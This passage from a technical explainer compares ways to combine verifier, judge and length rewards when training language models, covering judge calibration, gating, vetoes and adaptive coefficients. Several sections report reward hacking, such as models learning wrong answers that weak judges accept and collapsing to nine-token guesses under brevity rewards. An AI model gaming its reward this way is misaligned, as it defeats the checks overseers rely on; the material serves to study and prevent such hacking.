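The new method scored higher in 31 of the 45 individual comparisons. For both methods, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates all the trained scores somewhat. The two methods differ in their criteria, judge, stretching and gate, so the comparison supports the whole system but doesn't measure the effect of the stretching alone.

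### A test on mixed rewards

No published experiment appears to have tested plain ranks on a reward that adds judge ratings, verifier outcomes and penalties. The closest test is by Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, who work at the Chinese company Meituan. They combine a softened form of ranking with whitening. Their training mix has four kinds of task:

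- mathematics, with a correctness check and a length reward
- programming, with the same two kinds of reward
- instruction following, with a rule-based verifier and a judge that checks a list of criteria
- general writing, with a judge, a reward model and a length reward

The softened ranking sorts a term's scores within the group and measures the gap between each score and the next:

$$\mathrm{gap}_j = \log\left(1 + \frac{r_{j+1} - r_j}{\beta\, q}\right)$$

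Here $q$ is the term's interquartile range over the batch, and $\beta$ controls the compression. The method spaces the responses in proportion to these gaps and then converts their positions into values from a normal distribution. In the worked example with the 20,000-token response and $\beta q = 1$, the gap below the next-longest responses takes up 72% of the range, compared with 88% without the logarithm.

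The relative sizes of gaps within a group are therefore partly preserved, but the gaps always fill the same total range. Judge ratings that differ by a thousandth would still be spread across the whole scale, as with ordinary ranks. The code also needs a minimum for $q$, because $q$ is zero for a pass/fail term when fewer than a quarter of the batch passes.

Bai and colleagues tested the two steps separately on a smaller internal model. All scores in the table are from benchmarks after training, except in the first row.

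| Method | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Hard requests (Arena-Hard) | Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | Programming (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.6 | 59.6 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 82.9 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 60.2 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82.9 |
| GDPO | 78.6 | 58.5 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 83.5 |
| Softened ranks | 81.7 | 59.7 | 12.3 | 27.5 | 85.4 |
| Whitening | 81.3 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 84.2 |
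| Both | 83.6 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 21.5 | 85.4 |

The gain on instruction following is the most relevant because that task combines a verifier with a judge. Each step alone adds about 3 points to GDPO's result, and both together add 5. On creative writing, the combination did worst and the untrained model did best. Most other differences are small. In programming, for example, the gap between 83.5 and 85.4 is three problems out of 164. The paper reports one result per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

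It is also unclear whether removing overlap caused the gain from whitening. The method adds the whitened terms with equal coefficients, and three of the four tasks have only two terms. If those two terms have equal variances, whitening multiplies their sum by a constant and leaves their relative weights unchanged. The constant differs between tasks, so it changes how much each task counts after the final division over the batch. The gain could also come from whitening evening out unequal variances in the estimated matrix.

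Bai and colleagues then used both steps on LongCat-Flash, a larger model. The resulting model scored higher than a version trained with GRPO on 12 of 14 benchmarks, with the largest gain on hard requests, from 65.8% to 76.1%. Creative writing also improved, from 82.5% to 89.0%, the reverse of the small model's result. They did not train a version with GDPO at this size, so the gain over GRPO may come largely from standardising each term.

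## Calibrate judge ratings against outcomes

To calibrate a judge, the designer measures how often responses with each rating achieve a defined outcome, such as a correct answer, and replaces the rating with that frequency. The judge's scores and the verifier's outcomes are then both probabilities, with a pass counting as 1 and a failure as 0. Calibration also shows whether higher-rated responses are better, which standardising and ranking cannot do because they use only the ratings.

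### Fit the map

1. Collect responses from the model in training, rate them with the judge prompt and settings that training will use, and record whether each one achieved the outcome.
2. Fit an increasing map from rating to pass rate.
3. Test the map on prompts that played no part in the fit.
4. During training, replace each rating with its mapped probability before adding the terms.

Two methods are common for the second step. Logistic regression, also called Platt scaling, fits the curve $\sigma(aS+b)$, where $S$ is the rating and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. It estimates only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so it needs few labels, but the curve always has the same S shape. Isotonic regression starts from the observed pass rate at each rating. It merges neighboring ratings when the higher one has the lower pass rate, and repeats this until the pass rate never falls as the rating rises. If ratings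 of 6 and 7 were equally common and had pass rates of 15% and 10%, both would map to 12.5%.

*SCRIBE* (2026) uses a simple map from ratings to rewards. A judge rates each step of a tool-using model's work from 0 to 3, and a lookup table for each type of step adjusts the ratings according to how often the whole task succeeded. If steps rated 2 lead to success about as often as steps rated 3, the reward for a 2 goes up.

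The number of labels at each rating limits the precision of the map. If 60% of 100 independent responses rated 9 pass, the 95% interval for the pass rate is about ±10 percentage points. With 25 responses and the same pass rate, it is about ±19 points.

### An invented map for the worked example

Suppose that responses rated 7, 8 and 9 pass 10%, 20% and 60% of the time. These rates are invented, because the eight responses in the worked example are far too few to estimate them. Replacing each rating with its pass rate changes the judge's scores from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and increases their spread from 0.07 to 0.19.

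| Term | Effective weight with raw ratings | Effective weight with calibrated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 36% | 36% |
| Judge | 8% | 19% |
| Length penalty | 56% | 45% |

The advantage of response 7, which is correct but long, rises from 0.45 to 0.67, while the advantage of the wrong but short responses falls from 0.32 to 0.20. Most of the change comes from the step between ratings of 8 and 9, which is now 40 percentage points, compared with 10 for the step between 7 and 8. Standardising the ratings would have kept the two steps equal.

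Calibration doesn't correct an unlucky rating. With the judge's second set of ratings, the wrong response 3 still outscores the correct response 7. Noise in the ratings also flattens the map. If the judge would have given some of the 9s an 8 on another occasion, the pass rates at 8 and 9 are closer together, and so are the calibrated scores. A map fitted to single ratings is therefore usually too flat for averages of several ratings.

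### The spread shows how much the rating explains

If responses passed equally often at all three ratings, the map would assign each rating the same probability and the judge's spread would fall to zero. Standardising would still give this judge a spread of 1, the same as a judge whose ratings predict the outcome well.

The reason follows from splitting the variance of the outcome. Let $Y$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let $m(S)$ be the pass rate among responses rated $S$, which is the calibrated score. Then

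$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(m(S)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[m(S)\,(1-m(S))\big]$$

The outcome's variance is the sum of the variation between ratings and the variation that remains among responses with the same rating. The first part is the variance that the rating explains, and it equals the variance of the calibrated score. For the eight ratings in the example, the map predicts an overall pass rate of 27.5%, so the outcome has an expected variance of 0.199. The ratings explain 0.037 of this, or 18%, leaving 0.1625 unexplained.

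Calibration also ensures that, over the population used for the fit, the judge's scores vary no more than the outcome they predict. A perfect judge's scores would have the same spread as the verifier's outcomes, and a worse judge's scores would have a smaller spread without any adjustment by the designer.

Calibration sets the scale of the judge's scores relative to the other reward terms, but it controls how strongly each group of responses affects the update only if the algorithm skips GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

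The held-out test should measure explained variance as well as calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE), a common statistic, sorts predictions into bins, compares the average prediction in each bin with the actual pass rate, and averages the gaps. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that a judge that always predicts the overall pass rate has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, detects such a judge. For a perfectly calibrated score, it equals the unexplained variance, which is 0.1625 with the invented map and 0.199 with a constant prediction.

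### Check the map within groups

A map fitted to pooled responses can reward rating differences that don't predict passing within a group. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 60%, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 10%. The judge randomly rates each response 8 or 9 on the easy prompts and 7 or 8 on the hard ones. The pooled pass rates are then 10% for a rating of 7, 35% for 8 and 60% for 9. The map is perfectly calibrated over all the responses, but within a group it gives the higher-rated responses 25 percentage points more, even though the rating there doesn't predict which responses pass.

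The designer can detect this by calculating the covariance between outcome and calibrated score, and the variance of the calibrated score, within each group of a labelled sample. If the map holds within groups, the two are equal on average, so the ratio of covariance to variance is 1. A ratio of 0 means the scores only reflect which prompts are easy. The ratio is 2.2 in the worked example because both responses rated 9 passed and none of the others did, but only averages over many groups are reliable. If the ratio settles at 0.5, halving the calibrated differences corrects their size on average.

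### Training with calibrated rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor provide the most detailed test of a calibrated judge as a reward. Their judge is a language model with about 27 billion parameters and an added output layer. The layer uses the model's internal state to assign a probability to each of several named options, so the judge doesn't write a rating. Their employer, FuturixAI, trained this layer on general decisions, without data made for reward models.

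During training, the judge sees a mathematics problem and a response, without the reference answer, and has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". The code presents the options in both orders and averages the results, because judges tend to favour one position. It then applies a logistic map:

$$r = \sigma\big(1.036\,\mathrm{logit}(p) - 0.556\big)$$

Here $p$ is the averaged probability of "correct" and $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$. A raw probability of 0.8 becomes 0.71, and 0.5 becomes 0.36. The researchers fitted the two numbers to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept them fixed. The abstract's figure of about a hundred labels matches their tests on fixed datasets but not the training runs.

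They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with groups of eight, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Only the reward differed between runs. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same base model, ordinary answer probabilities, calibrated | 75.5% |
| Decision judge, calibrated | 76.8% |
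| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the decision judge worked about as well as training with the answer key, with a 95% interval of −1.75 to 1.50 points for the difference. The judge's calibration also carried over to answers from the model being trained, which were not used in the fit. Across 25,600 training responses, its ECE was 0.074, versus 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The decision judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign that the model had learned to get inflated scores from it.

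The experiment doesn't show that calibration caused the gain, because both judges went through the same calibration procedure and no run used uncalibrated scores. The logistic map for the decision judge is close to a plain shift on the logit scale, and an increasing map leaves the order of responses unchanged. The decision judge's lead over the ordinary judge is 1.3 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 3.1 that includes zero. Each result comes from a single run, and a 27-billion-parameter judge may be unusually hard for such a small model to fool. The results do support the claim that a strong judge's probability of correctness can replace an answer key on ordinary mathematics problems.

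Calibration was less successful on hard problems. The researchers also trained on 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, with partial credit for the steps before the first error. The judge gave these answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The resulting model reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for a model trained with the answer key, although that difference could be chance. The judge was also overconfident in a separate test on programming problems. Only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 before calibration were right, probably because a judge that reads code without running it misses rare cases. Refitting the calibration map on 100 labelled code answers lowered the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

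### The map ages

A map from ratings to pass rates can become outdated as the model improves. Suppose the odds of a correct answer double, while right and wrong answers each still receive the same mix of ratings. The invented pass rates of 10%, 20% and 60% then become 18%, 33% and 75%. The old probabilities are all too low, but the gap between ratings of 8 and 9 grows only from 40 to 42 percentage points, so the advantages hardly change.

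The more serious problem arises when the model learns to write wrong answers that the judge rates highly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward was a judge's calibrated probability that an answer was correct. Wang fitted each logistic map to responses the models wrote before this training, then froze it. The table shows the smaller model's results over 150 steps.

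| Judge | Accuracy on new problems | Share of its answers that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% |

With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of wrong answers above a fixed acceptance threshold rose from 27% at the start to 86% late in training. Most of the damage came within about 26 steps on average. So a map from ratings to outcomes does not stay valid for long, even when it is fitted to the model's own responses. A control run that rewarded correct answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave no detectable gain for the smaller model. The smaller model's failure to improve may therefore have had causes other than the judge, but the fall in accuracy under weak judges is hard to explain by those causes.

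Judges that separated right from wrong answers better at the start were fooled less. This fits the stable results of Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 68% to 89% for Wang's judges. But Agnihotri and Kapoor's training also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Wang's did not, so the quality of the judge may not be the only reason for the stability.

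*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term judge drift for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with human evaluators as the cases it rates change. It reports that repeatedly recalibrating the judge by rewriting its prompt can restore performance. If the judge has failed so badly that right and wrong answers receive the same ratings, refitting the map from ratings to outcomes produces a flat map, and the ratings no longer affect the reward.

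To decide when to refit, Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, label a small sample from each new model and test whether the outcomes differ on average from the calibrated scores. The calibration map held for three of the models they compared but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose true scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted. This test suits evaluation, where the level of the scores matters. In GRPO, it can raise a false alarm because a shift shared by the whole group cancels out. It can also miss a judge whose scores have the right average but no longer separate good responses from bad ones. The within-group ratio described above is a better test for training, and it needs no extra labels on prompts with a verifier.

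### Use confidence and disagreement

When there are too few labels for a map, a designer can still use a judge's own uncertainty. *Judging the Judges* combines two judges with different weaknesses. The code calculates each judge's probability-weighted rating on a scale from 1 to 5, and the variance $\mathrm{Var}_j$ around it. It then gives each judge a weight of

$$c_j = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}_j}$$

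and averages the two ratings with these weights. A judge that puts all its probability on one rating has a weight of 1, and one split evenly between 1 and 5 has a weight of 0.2.

This formula gives confident judges more weight, even when they are wrong. In one logged case, the instructions required an answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response argued the opposite. GPT-4o-mini gave it an average rating of 4.99, and a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. Ratings with a mean of 4.99 on this scale can have a variance of at most 0.04, so GPT-4o-mini had a weight of at least 0.96.

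The second mechanism handles such cases. If the judges' ratings differ by more than a set amount (1.2 points in the medical runs), the code replaces the response's reward with the mean reward of the responses on which the judges agreed well enough, which makes the response's advantage zero. In a combined reward, it would be better to replace only the judge term, so that the verifier's outcome still counts.

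A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the best single judge scored 0.339 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. It scored 0.330 with confidence weighting alone and 0.364 with the disagreement rule added. On a set of difficult science questions, the gain over the best single judge was too small to distinguish from chance.

The medical gain is also less certain than it looks. With another pair of judges and a smaller test set, disagreement thresholds of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 points gave scores of 0.301, 0.330 and 0.273. These jumps suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, and the reported intervals for HealthBench account only for the choice of test prompts.

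In another set of runs, the rule removed about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.61% of those removed. So the judges disagreed mostly because GPT-4o-mini was consistently more lenient. If labels were available, fitting a separate map for each judge would remove much of that difference, and the rule would then mainly filter out genuine conflicts.

### What pass/fail verdicts conceal

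Some designers reduce the judge's ratings to pass or fail, which also gives the judge and the verifier the same range. With the invented map, a cutoff between 8 and 9 would keep 95% of the explained variance, but one between 7 and 8 would keep only 28%.

Pass/fail verdicts also hide changes during training. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.6 and every score's distance from it doubles, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.8 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.2. No verdict changes, although the failing response has become much worse.

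Keeping a middle grade between pass and fail can reveal the standard deviation of the underlying scores. Cole proves this for normally distributed scores with fixed cutoffs. The share of responses below one cutoff determines only how many standard deviations that cutoff lies from the mean. A middle grade adds a second cutoff, which is enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation. For example, if half the responses pass at a cutoff of 0.6, the mean is 0.6, but the standard deviation could be anything. If 16% also fall below a second cutoff at 0.3, that cutoff is about one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is about 0.3.

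To test this, Cole used ratings from training a 4-billion-parameter model. A 27-billion-parameter judge scored seven criteria as not met, partly met or met. Cole then stretched the scores on one criterion at a time in two datasets, making 14 artificial changes. All 14 could be detected from the three grades, but none from the pass/fail verdicts. However, four searches for a change that stayed completely hidden during ordinary training found none, so the practical risk is unclear. The model of hidden scores also failed to fit a third dataset, HealthBench.

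If a model learns a style that raises all criteria in the same proportions as real improvement would, more grades can't reveal the difference, and even continuous scores look the same. Cole constructed two cases with identical tables of grades but implied true accuracies 18 percentage points apart. Only outcomes from outside the judge can separate such cases. The cutoffs also moved during Cole's training runs by more than sampling error would explain, which is another reason to refit a calibration map.

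### Qualities without a verifier outcome

No program checks whether a response is helpful or has the right tone, so calibrating ratings of these qualities requires human labels. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 scores from an expert panel to fit an isotonic map for each combination of three judges and four qualities, such as clinical reasoning. The judges were stricter than the experts, so the maps raised every score. Because the maximum remained 5, the maps also compressed the range, which would reduce the judges' influence in a combined reward.

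Splitting a few hundred labels across many judges and criteria can leave few labels for each pair of judge and criterion. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends partial pooling, which pulls a pair's estimate towards the average of all pairs when that pair has few labels. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) also uses a small labelled set, and treats ratings as ordered categories with steps between them that need not be equal, as in the invented map.

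Calibrating against human labels doesn't fully put scores in a common unit. A calibrated tone rating might give the probability that a human reader approves of the tone, but ten more percentage points of approval aren't necessarily worth ten more points of correctness. The designer still has to choose how much approval is worth relative to correctness.

The number of tokens is known exactly, so there is no probability to estimate for length, but calibrating the judge makes the length penalty easier to interpret. The worked example deducts half a point per 1,000 tokens above the limit, so 1,000 extra tokens count against a response as much as a fall of 50 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. A designer who would accept those tokens for a gain of 5 percentage points should use a tenth of that penalty.

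### When a verifier already checks the answer

Calibrating a judge to the verifier's outcome can be pointless where the verifier already runs, because a prediction of the outcome adds no information once the outcome is known. In a group with both passes and failures, adding the calibrated score to the verifier's reward counts correctness twice. If every response fails, the calibrated judge still gives 0.6 to a wrong answer rated 9 and 0.1 to one rated 7, so training favours the wrong answers that look most correct. In the all-fail version of the worked example, calibration doubles the judge's effective weight from 7% to 14%.

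Experiments also suggest a limited benefit from judge ratings. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's hard-problem runs, adding the judge's credit for correct early steps to the answer key changed accuracy by 0.4 points (interval −1.3 to 2.1). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) found that using a judge directly as the reward gave worse average results than a rule-based verifier for every model tested. The judge was more useful for rechecking answers that the verifier had rejected. Using those checks to estimate the verifier's error rate and correct the updates for it gave better results than rechecking alone in 22 of 24 comparisons.

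A judge can be more useful if it measures something the verifier does not. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a response received a bonus if it passed the verifier and the judge rated its quality above that judge's average. The bonus generally raised response quality, as measured with the same judging prompt. On most other measures, however, the paper's own method did better without a judge.

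A judge calibrated to correctness is therefore most useful on prompts where the verifier cannot run, such as problems without a reference answer. When the verifier can run, the judge should rate a quality other than correctness and be calibrated against labeled outcomes for that quality.

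## Set priorities, choose a fix and check the balance

Rescaling can give every term the same spread, but the designer may still care more about correctness than brevity. The model may also learn brevity much faster than correctness, since stopping sooner is easier than solving more problems. Designers usually express a priority with a larger coefficient. In the experiments below, it worked better to give the secondary reward only when the response achieves the main goal.

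### Smaller coefficients barely changed length

Liu and colleagues tested both approaches on the 7-billion-parameter model from their mathematics experiment, using the same rewards for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness coefficient at 1 and lowered the length coefficient. In a second set of runs, they gated the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. The table shows accuracy on AIME and the share of responses over the limit. Before training, accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of responses were over the limit.

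| Who can earn the length reward | Length coefficient | GRPO: accuracy, too long | GDPO: accuracy, too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any response | 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Any response | 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% |
| Any response | 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% |
| Any response | 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% |
| Correct responses only | 1 | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| Correct responses only | 0.75 | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
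| Correct responses only | 0.5 | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| Correct responses only | 0.25 | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Without the gate, cutting the length coefficient from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit, and only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect. Adding the gate while keeping the coefficient at 1 had a much larger effect. With GDPO, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong responses from 2.1% to 29.2%.

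AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the GDPO gain is about one and a half problems. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, gating at a coefficient of 1 raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% and left GRPO's at 68.3%. Part of the gain comes from letting the model write more. The lowest coefficient in the ungated runs was 0.25, so they don't show whether a much smaller one would have given the same trade-off between accuracy and length.

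Liu and colleagues report that the coefficient works more predictably once the length reward is gated. The GRPO results support this because overlong responses rise steadily from 29% to 51% as the coefficient falls. With GDPO, nearly all of the change happens between coefficients of 1 and 0.75.

### What a coefficient offers in exchange

A calculation shows why gating can work when a smaller coefficient doesn't. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem within the limit and a 30% chance if it runs over. For an easy problem, the chances are 90% and 95%. The last three columns give the average total reward.

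| Problem | Response | Chance of being correct | Length coefficient 1 | Length coefficient 0.25 | Gated, length coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Short | 10% | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Hard | Long | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Easy | Short | 90% | 1.90 | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| Easy | Long | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In a plain sum with a length coefficient of $w$, the long response has a higher expected reward only if the extra tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by more than $w$. At 0.5, that means more than 50 percentage points. In the GRPO run with a coefficient of 1, bringing nearly all AIME responses within the limit lowered accuracy by about 5 points on average. The difference between coefficients of 1 and 0.5 probably mattered on few problems.

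With gating, a short response earns $(1+w)$ times its chance of being correct, so the long response earns more only if it multiplies that chance by more than $1+w$. It triples the chance on the hard problem, so the model should use the extra tokens there, but it barely changes the chance on the easy problem, where the short response still earns more.

A small coefficient also gives little protection when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges any remaining differences. *Multi-Reward Hacking* gives this as the reason no coefficient is safe on hard prompts. GDPO applies its coefficients after standardising, so a small one reduces the pressure, but no other term counteracts it in such a group. The gate removes the pressure completely because it gives every wrong answer a total of zero.

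### The same gate with a tighter limit

*Multi-Reward Hacking* tested gating on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using a brevity reward for responses under 200 tokens. Its gated reward is

$$R = V\,\frac{1+\lambda B}{1+\lambda}$$

where $V$ is the verifier outcome, $B$ is 1 for a short response and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ was 1 in the experiments. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. These are half of Liu and colleagues' gated totals of 0, 1 and 2, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either version.

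The table gives the share of new problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts, followed by the average length in tokens.

| Reward | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.0%, 479 | 7.6%, 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1%, 328 | 63.4%, 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal coefficients | 13.8%, 9 | 22.0%, 9 |
| Coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2%, 40 | 21.3%, 9 |
| Each term standardised (MO-GRPO) | 15.1%, 9 | 21.7%, 9 |
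| Paid only if correct and short | 14.2%, 9 | 21.9%, 9 |
| Gated brevity | 45.3%, 220 | 58.1%, 175 |

Most of the ungated runs ended with nine-token responses that contained only a guess. A brevity coefficient one ninth as large as the correctness coefficient didn't prevent this. The untrained models rarely solved these problems, so most early groups probably contained no correct answer, and in those groups the brevity coefficient's small size made no difference.

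Standardising each term also failed, because it treats both goals as equally important. Rewarding only responses that were both correct and short failed because correct long answers received nothing, so training did not reinforce the reasoning that most problems need. A gate should therefore always reward a response for meeting the main goal, and add more if it also meets the secondary one.

In another test, the second reward was deliberately flawed and gave credit for any negative final answer. With a coefficient of 0.1 for this reward, the 4-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6% of problems, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 4.0% and answered nearly every question with a negative number. With gating, the larger model solved 63.2% and the smaller one 49.4%. A coefficient that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

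### Gate the worked example

Suppose the worked example counts the judge's rating and the length penalty only for correct answers. Response 1 then has a total of 1.9, response 7 has 0.9 and the six wrong responses have 0. Their advantages are 2.36, 0.84 and −0.53. Training no longer favours the wrong but short responses, which previously had an advantage of 0.32.

A gated penalty, unlike a gated bonus, can push a correct answer's total below that of a wrong one. If response 7 had lost 2 points for length instead of 1, its total would be −0.1, below every wrong answer. The designer can avoid this by keeping the penalty smaller than the reward for a correct answer, or by giving a bonus for short correct answers instead.

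Gating also makes effective weights harder to interpret. In the gated example, they are 61% for the verifier, 55% for the judge and −16% for the penalty. The judge's weight has risen from 8% because its gated score is 0.9 for both correct answers and 0 for all others, so it repeats the verifier's outcome and doesn't help to choose between the two correct answers. The penalty's weight is negative because only a correct response incurred it. With a gate, the secondary terms' effective weights are more useful when calculated among the correct responses alone.

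### What gating costs

A gated reward gives no signal when every answer is wrong, which is common on hard prompts. A format reward is therefore often a poor candidate for gating. If the verifier can find the answer only when the format is right, a model that hasn't yet learned the format would get no reward for learning it.

Gating also increases the effect of verifier errors on the reward. With Liu and colleagues' reward, a correct short answer that the verifier rejects loses 2 points instead of 1. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns the length reward as well as the correctness reward.

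A third problem arises when every answer in a group is correct, because only the secondary rewards then determine the advantages. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) show how much GDPO can enlarge small differences in such groups. If one of eight correct responses scores 0.01 lower than the others for length, its standardised total is −2.47. By comparison, a wrong answer gets −1.87 in a group where four responses are wrong and four are correct and earn the full reward for length. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that their GDPO runs may have wasted updates in a similar way, on length scores between 0.61 and 0.76 in groups where every response passed the gate.

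Leng and colleagues trained models with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Removing all gated rewards raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average by 7.9 points compared with GDPO but lowered its writing average by 5.3 points. Halving the gated rewards' coefficients instead improved mathematics far less.

Their own method changes each gated reward's standardised scores only as much as needed to satisfy two rules. A response with a higher main score can't receive a lower secondary score, and in the default version all responses with a perfect main score receive the same secondary score. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the mathematics average rose from 41.3 to 48.8 and the average over 15 benchmarks rose from 54.3 to 58.7.

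With a pass/fail verifier, the second rule removes all length differences between correct answers. Correct mathematics answers earned lower length rewards by the end of training, so the model again gained accuracy but lost some brevity. A designer who needs short answers could instead set a minimum value for the length term's divisor.

### Gates for graded scores

When the main score is a fraction, a gate needs a threshold, and a response just above it can earn far more reward than one just below. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compares threshold gates with multiplying the main score by a length factor. Multiplication matched the task reward of ordinary GRPO while controlling length. Threshold gates earned less task reward and produced overly short responses.

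*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes another gradual gate, which multiplies the secondary rewards by $F\,\sigma(F)$, where $F$ is an answer score between 0 and 1 and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 at $F=0$, 0.31 at $F=0.5$ and 0.73 at $F=1$, so even a perfect answer receives only 73% of the secondary rewards. The designer must allow for this when choosing the coefficients for those rewards.

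### Hard vetoes

Unlike a gate, which withholds a bonus, a veto cancels points that a response has already earned. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by a series of pass/fail checks for known exploits, so failing any one check makes the whole reward zero. Yu and colleagues apply the same rule to responses that get stuck in repetition or mix languages.

Singh and colleagues use a narrower veto in their model for ranking medical orders. A serious failure sets the score for that category to its minimum of −3 but doesn't affect the other four. With their coefficients, a perfect response totals 28.5. A catastrophic safety failure alone lowers this to 16.5 and a wrong decision alone lowers it to 10.5, so the unsafe response still scores higher than the safe one with the wrong decision. If safety must come first, the veto has to apply to the whole total.

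A judge's instructions can also include a veto. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) ends each category's description with a condition, such as giving advice that delays urgent care, that makes the response fail that category whatever else it contains. A response can make up for an ordinary deduction by adding material that earns points, but nothing it adds can restore credit in a failed category. High scores in other categories can still compensate for the failure.

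A veto value slightly below the lowest ordinary total avoids two problems. If the value were zero in the worked example, a veto would raise the totals of responses 4 and 8, which are −0.8 and −0.3. An extremely low value would shrink the differences among the other responses, as the 20,000-token response did.

Vetoes need accurate checks. If ten independent checks each reject 2% of good responses by mistake, 18% of good responses would lose their whole reward. Vetoes are therefore better suited to properties that a program can detect reliably than to qualities that a judge has to estimate.

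### Coefficients that change during training

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with four rewards, for the correct verdict, the quality of the reasoning, efficiency and format. The model learned the format within about 50 steps, while the other rewards were still improving. The researchers therefore adjust the coefficients during training, starting from

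$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,\big(1+\alpha\,(\rho_k-\bar{R}_k)\big)$$

where $\rho_k$ is a target for reward $k$, $\bar{R}_k$ is its average in the current batch and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The code uses a larger $\alpha$ when a reward is below its target than when it is above. It keeps $\tilde{w}_k$ between a minimum and a maximum, then moves the old coefficient part of the way towards it.

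The table gives the trained judge's accuracy on two tests of whether a judge prefers the better response.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed coefficients | 87.45% | 83.98% |
| GRPO, adaptive coefficients | 89.98% | 85.64% |
| GDPO, fixed coefficients | 89.74% | 84.98% |
| GDPO, adaptive coefficients | 91.33% | 87.54% |

Adaptive coefficients outperformed fixed ones by 1.6 to 2.6 points in all four comparisons. Each comparison used only one fixed setting, so better fixed coefficients might have closed the gap.

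The rule raises the coefficient of any reward below its target, whatever the reason. Suppose a reward averages 0.5 against a target of 0.8, with $\alpha = 1$, and each update moves the coefficient a tenth of the way to the value the rule gives. The coefficient then grows by 3% per update and doubles after about 24 updates. If the model can't reach the target, or the judge's ratings are mostly noise, the coefficient keeps growing until it reaches its maximum.

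Adaptive coefficients also don't guarantee that one goal comes first. *Multi-Reward Hacking* included a Lagrangian method, which treats rewards as constraints and adjusts their weights during training. In the brevity test, it solved 14.0% and 22.2% of problems, about as few as equal coefficients did.

### Separate policies for separate rewards

Another approach avoids adding the rewards at all. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train one policy for each reward and a shared negative policy that learns what failure on any of the rewards looks like. A policy here is a language model's way of choosing its next token. All the policies use the same network, each with its own learned prefix. To generate a token, the code combines their scores for each possible next token:

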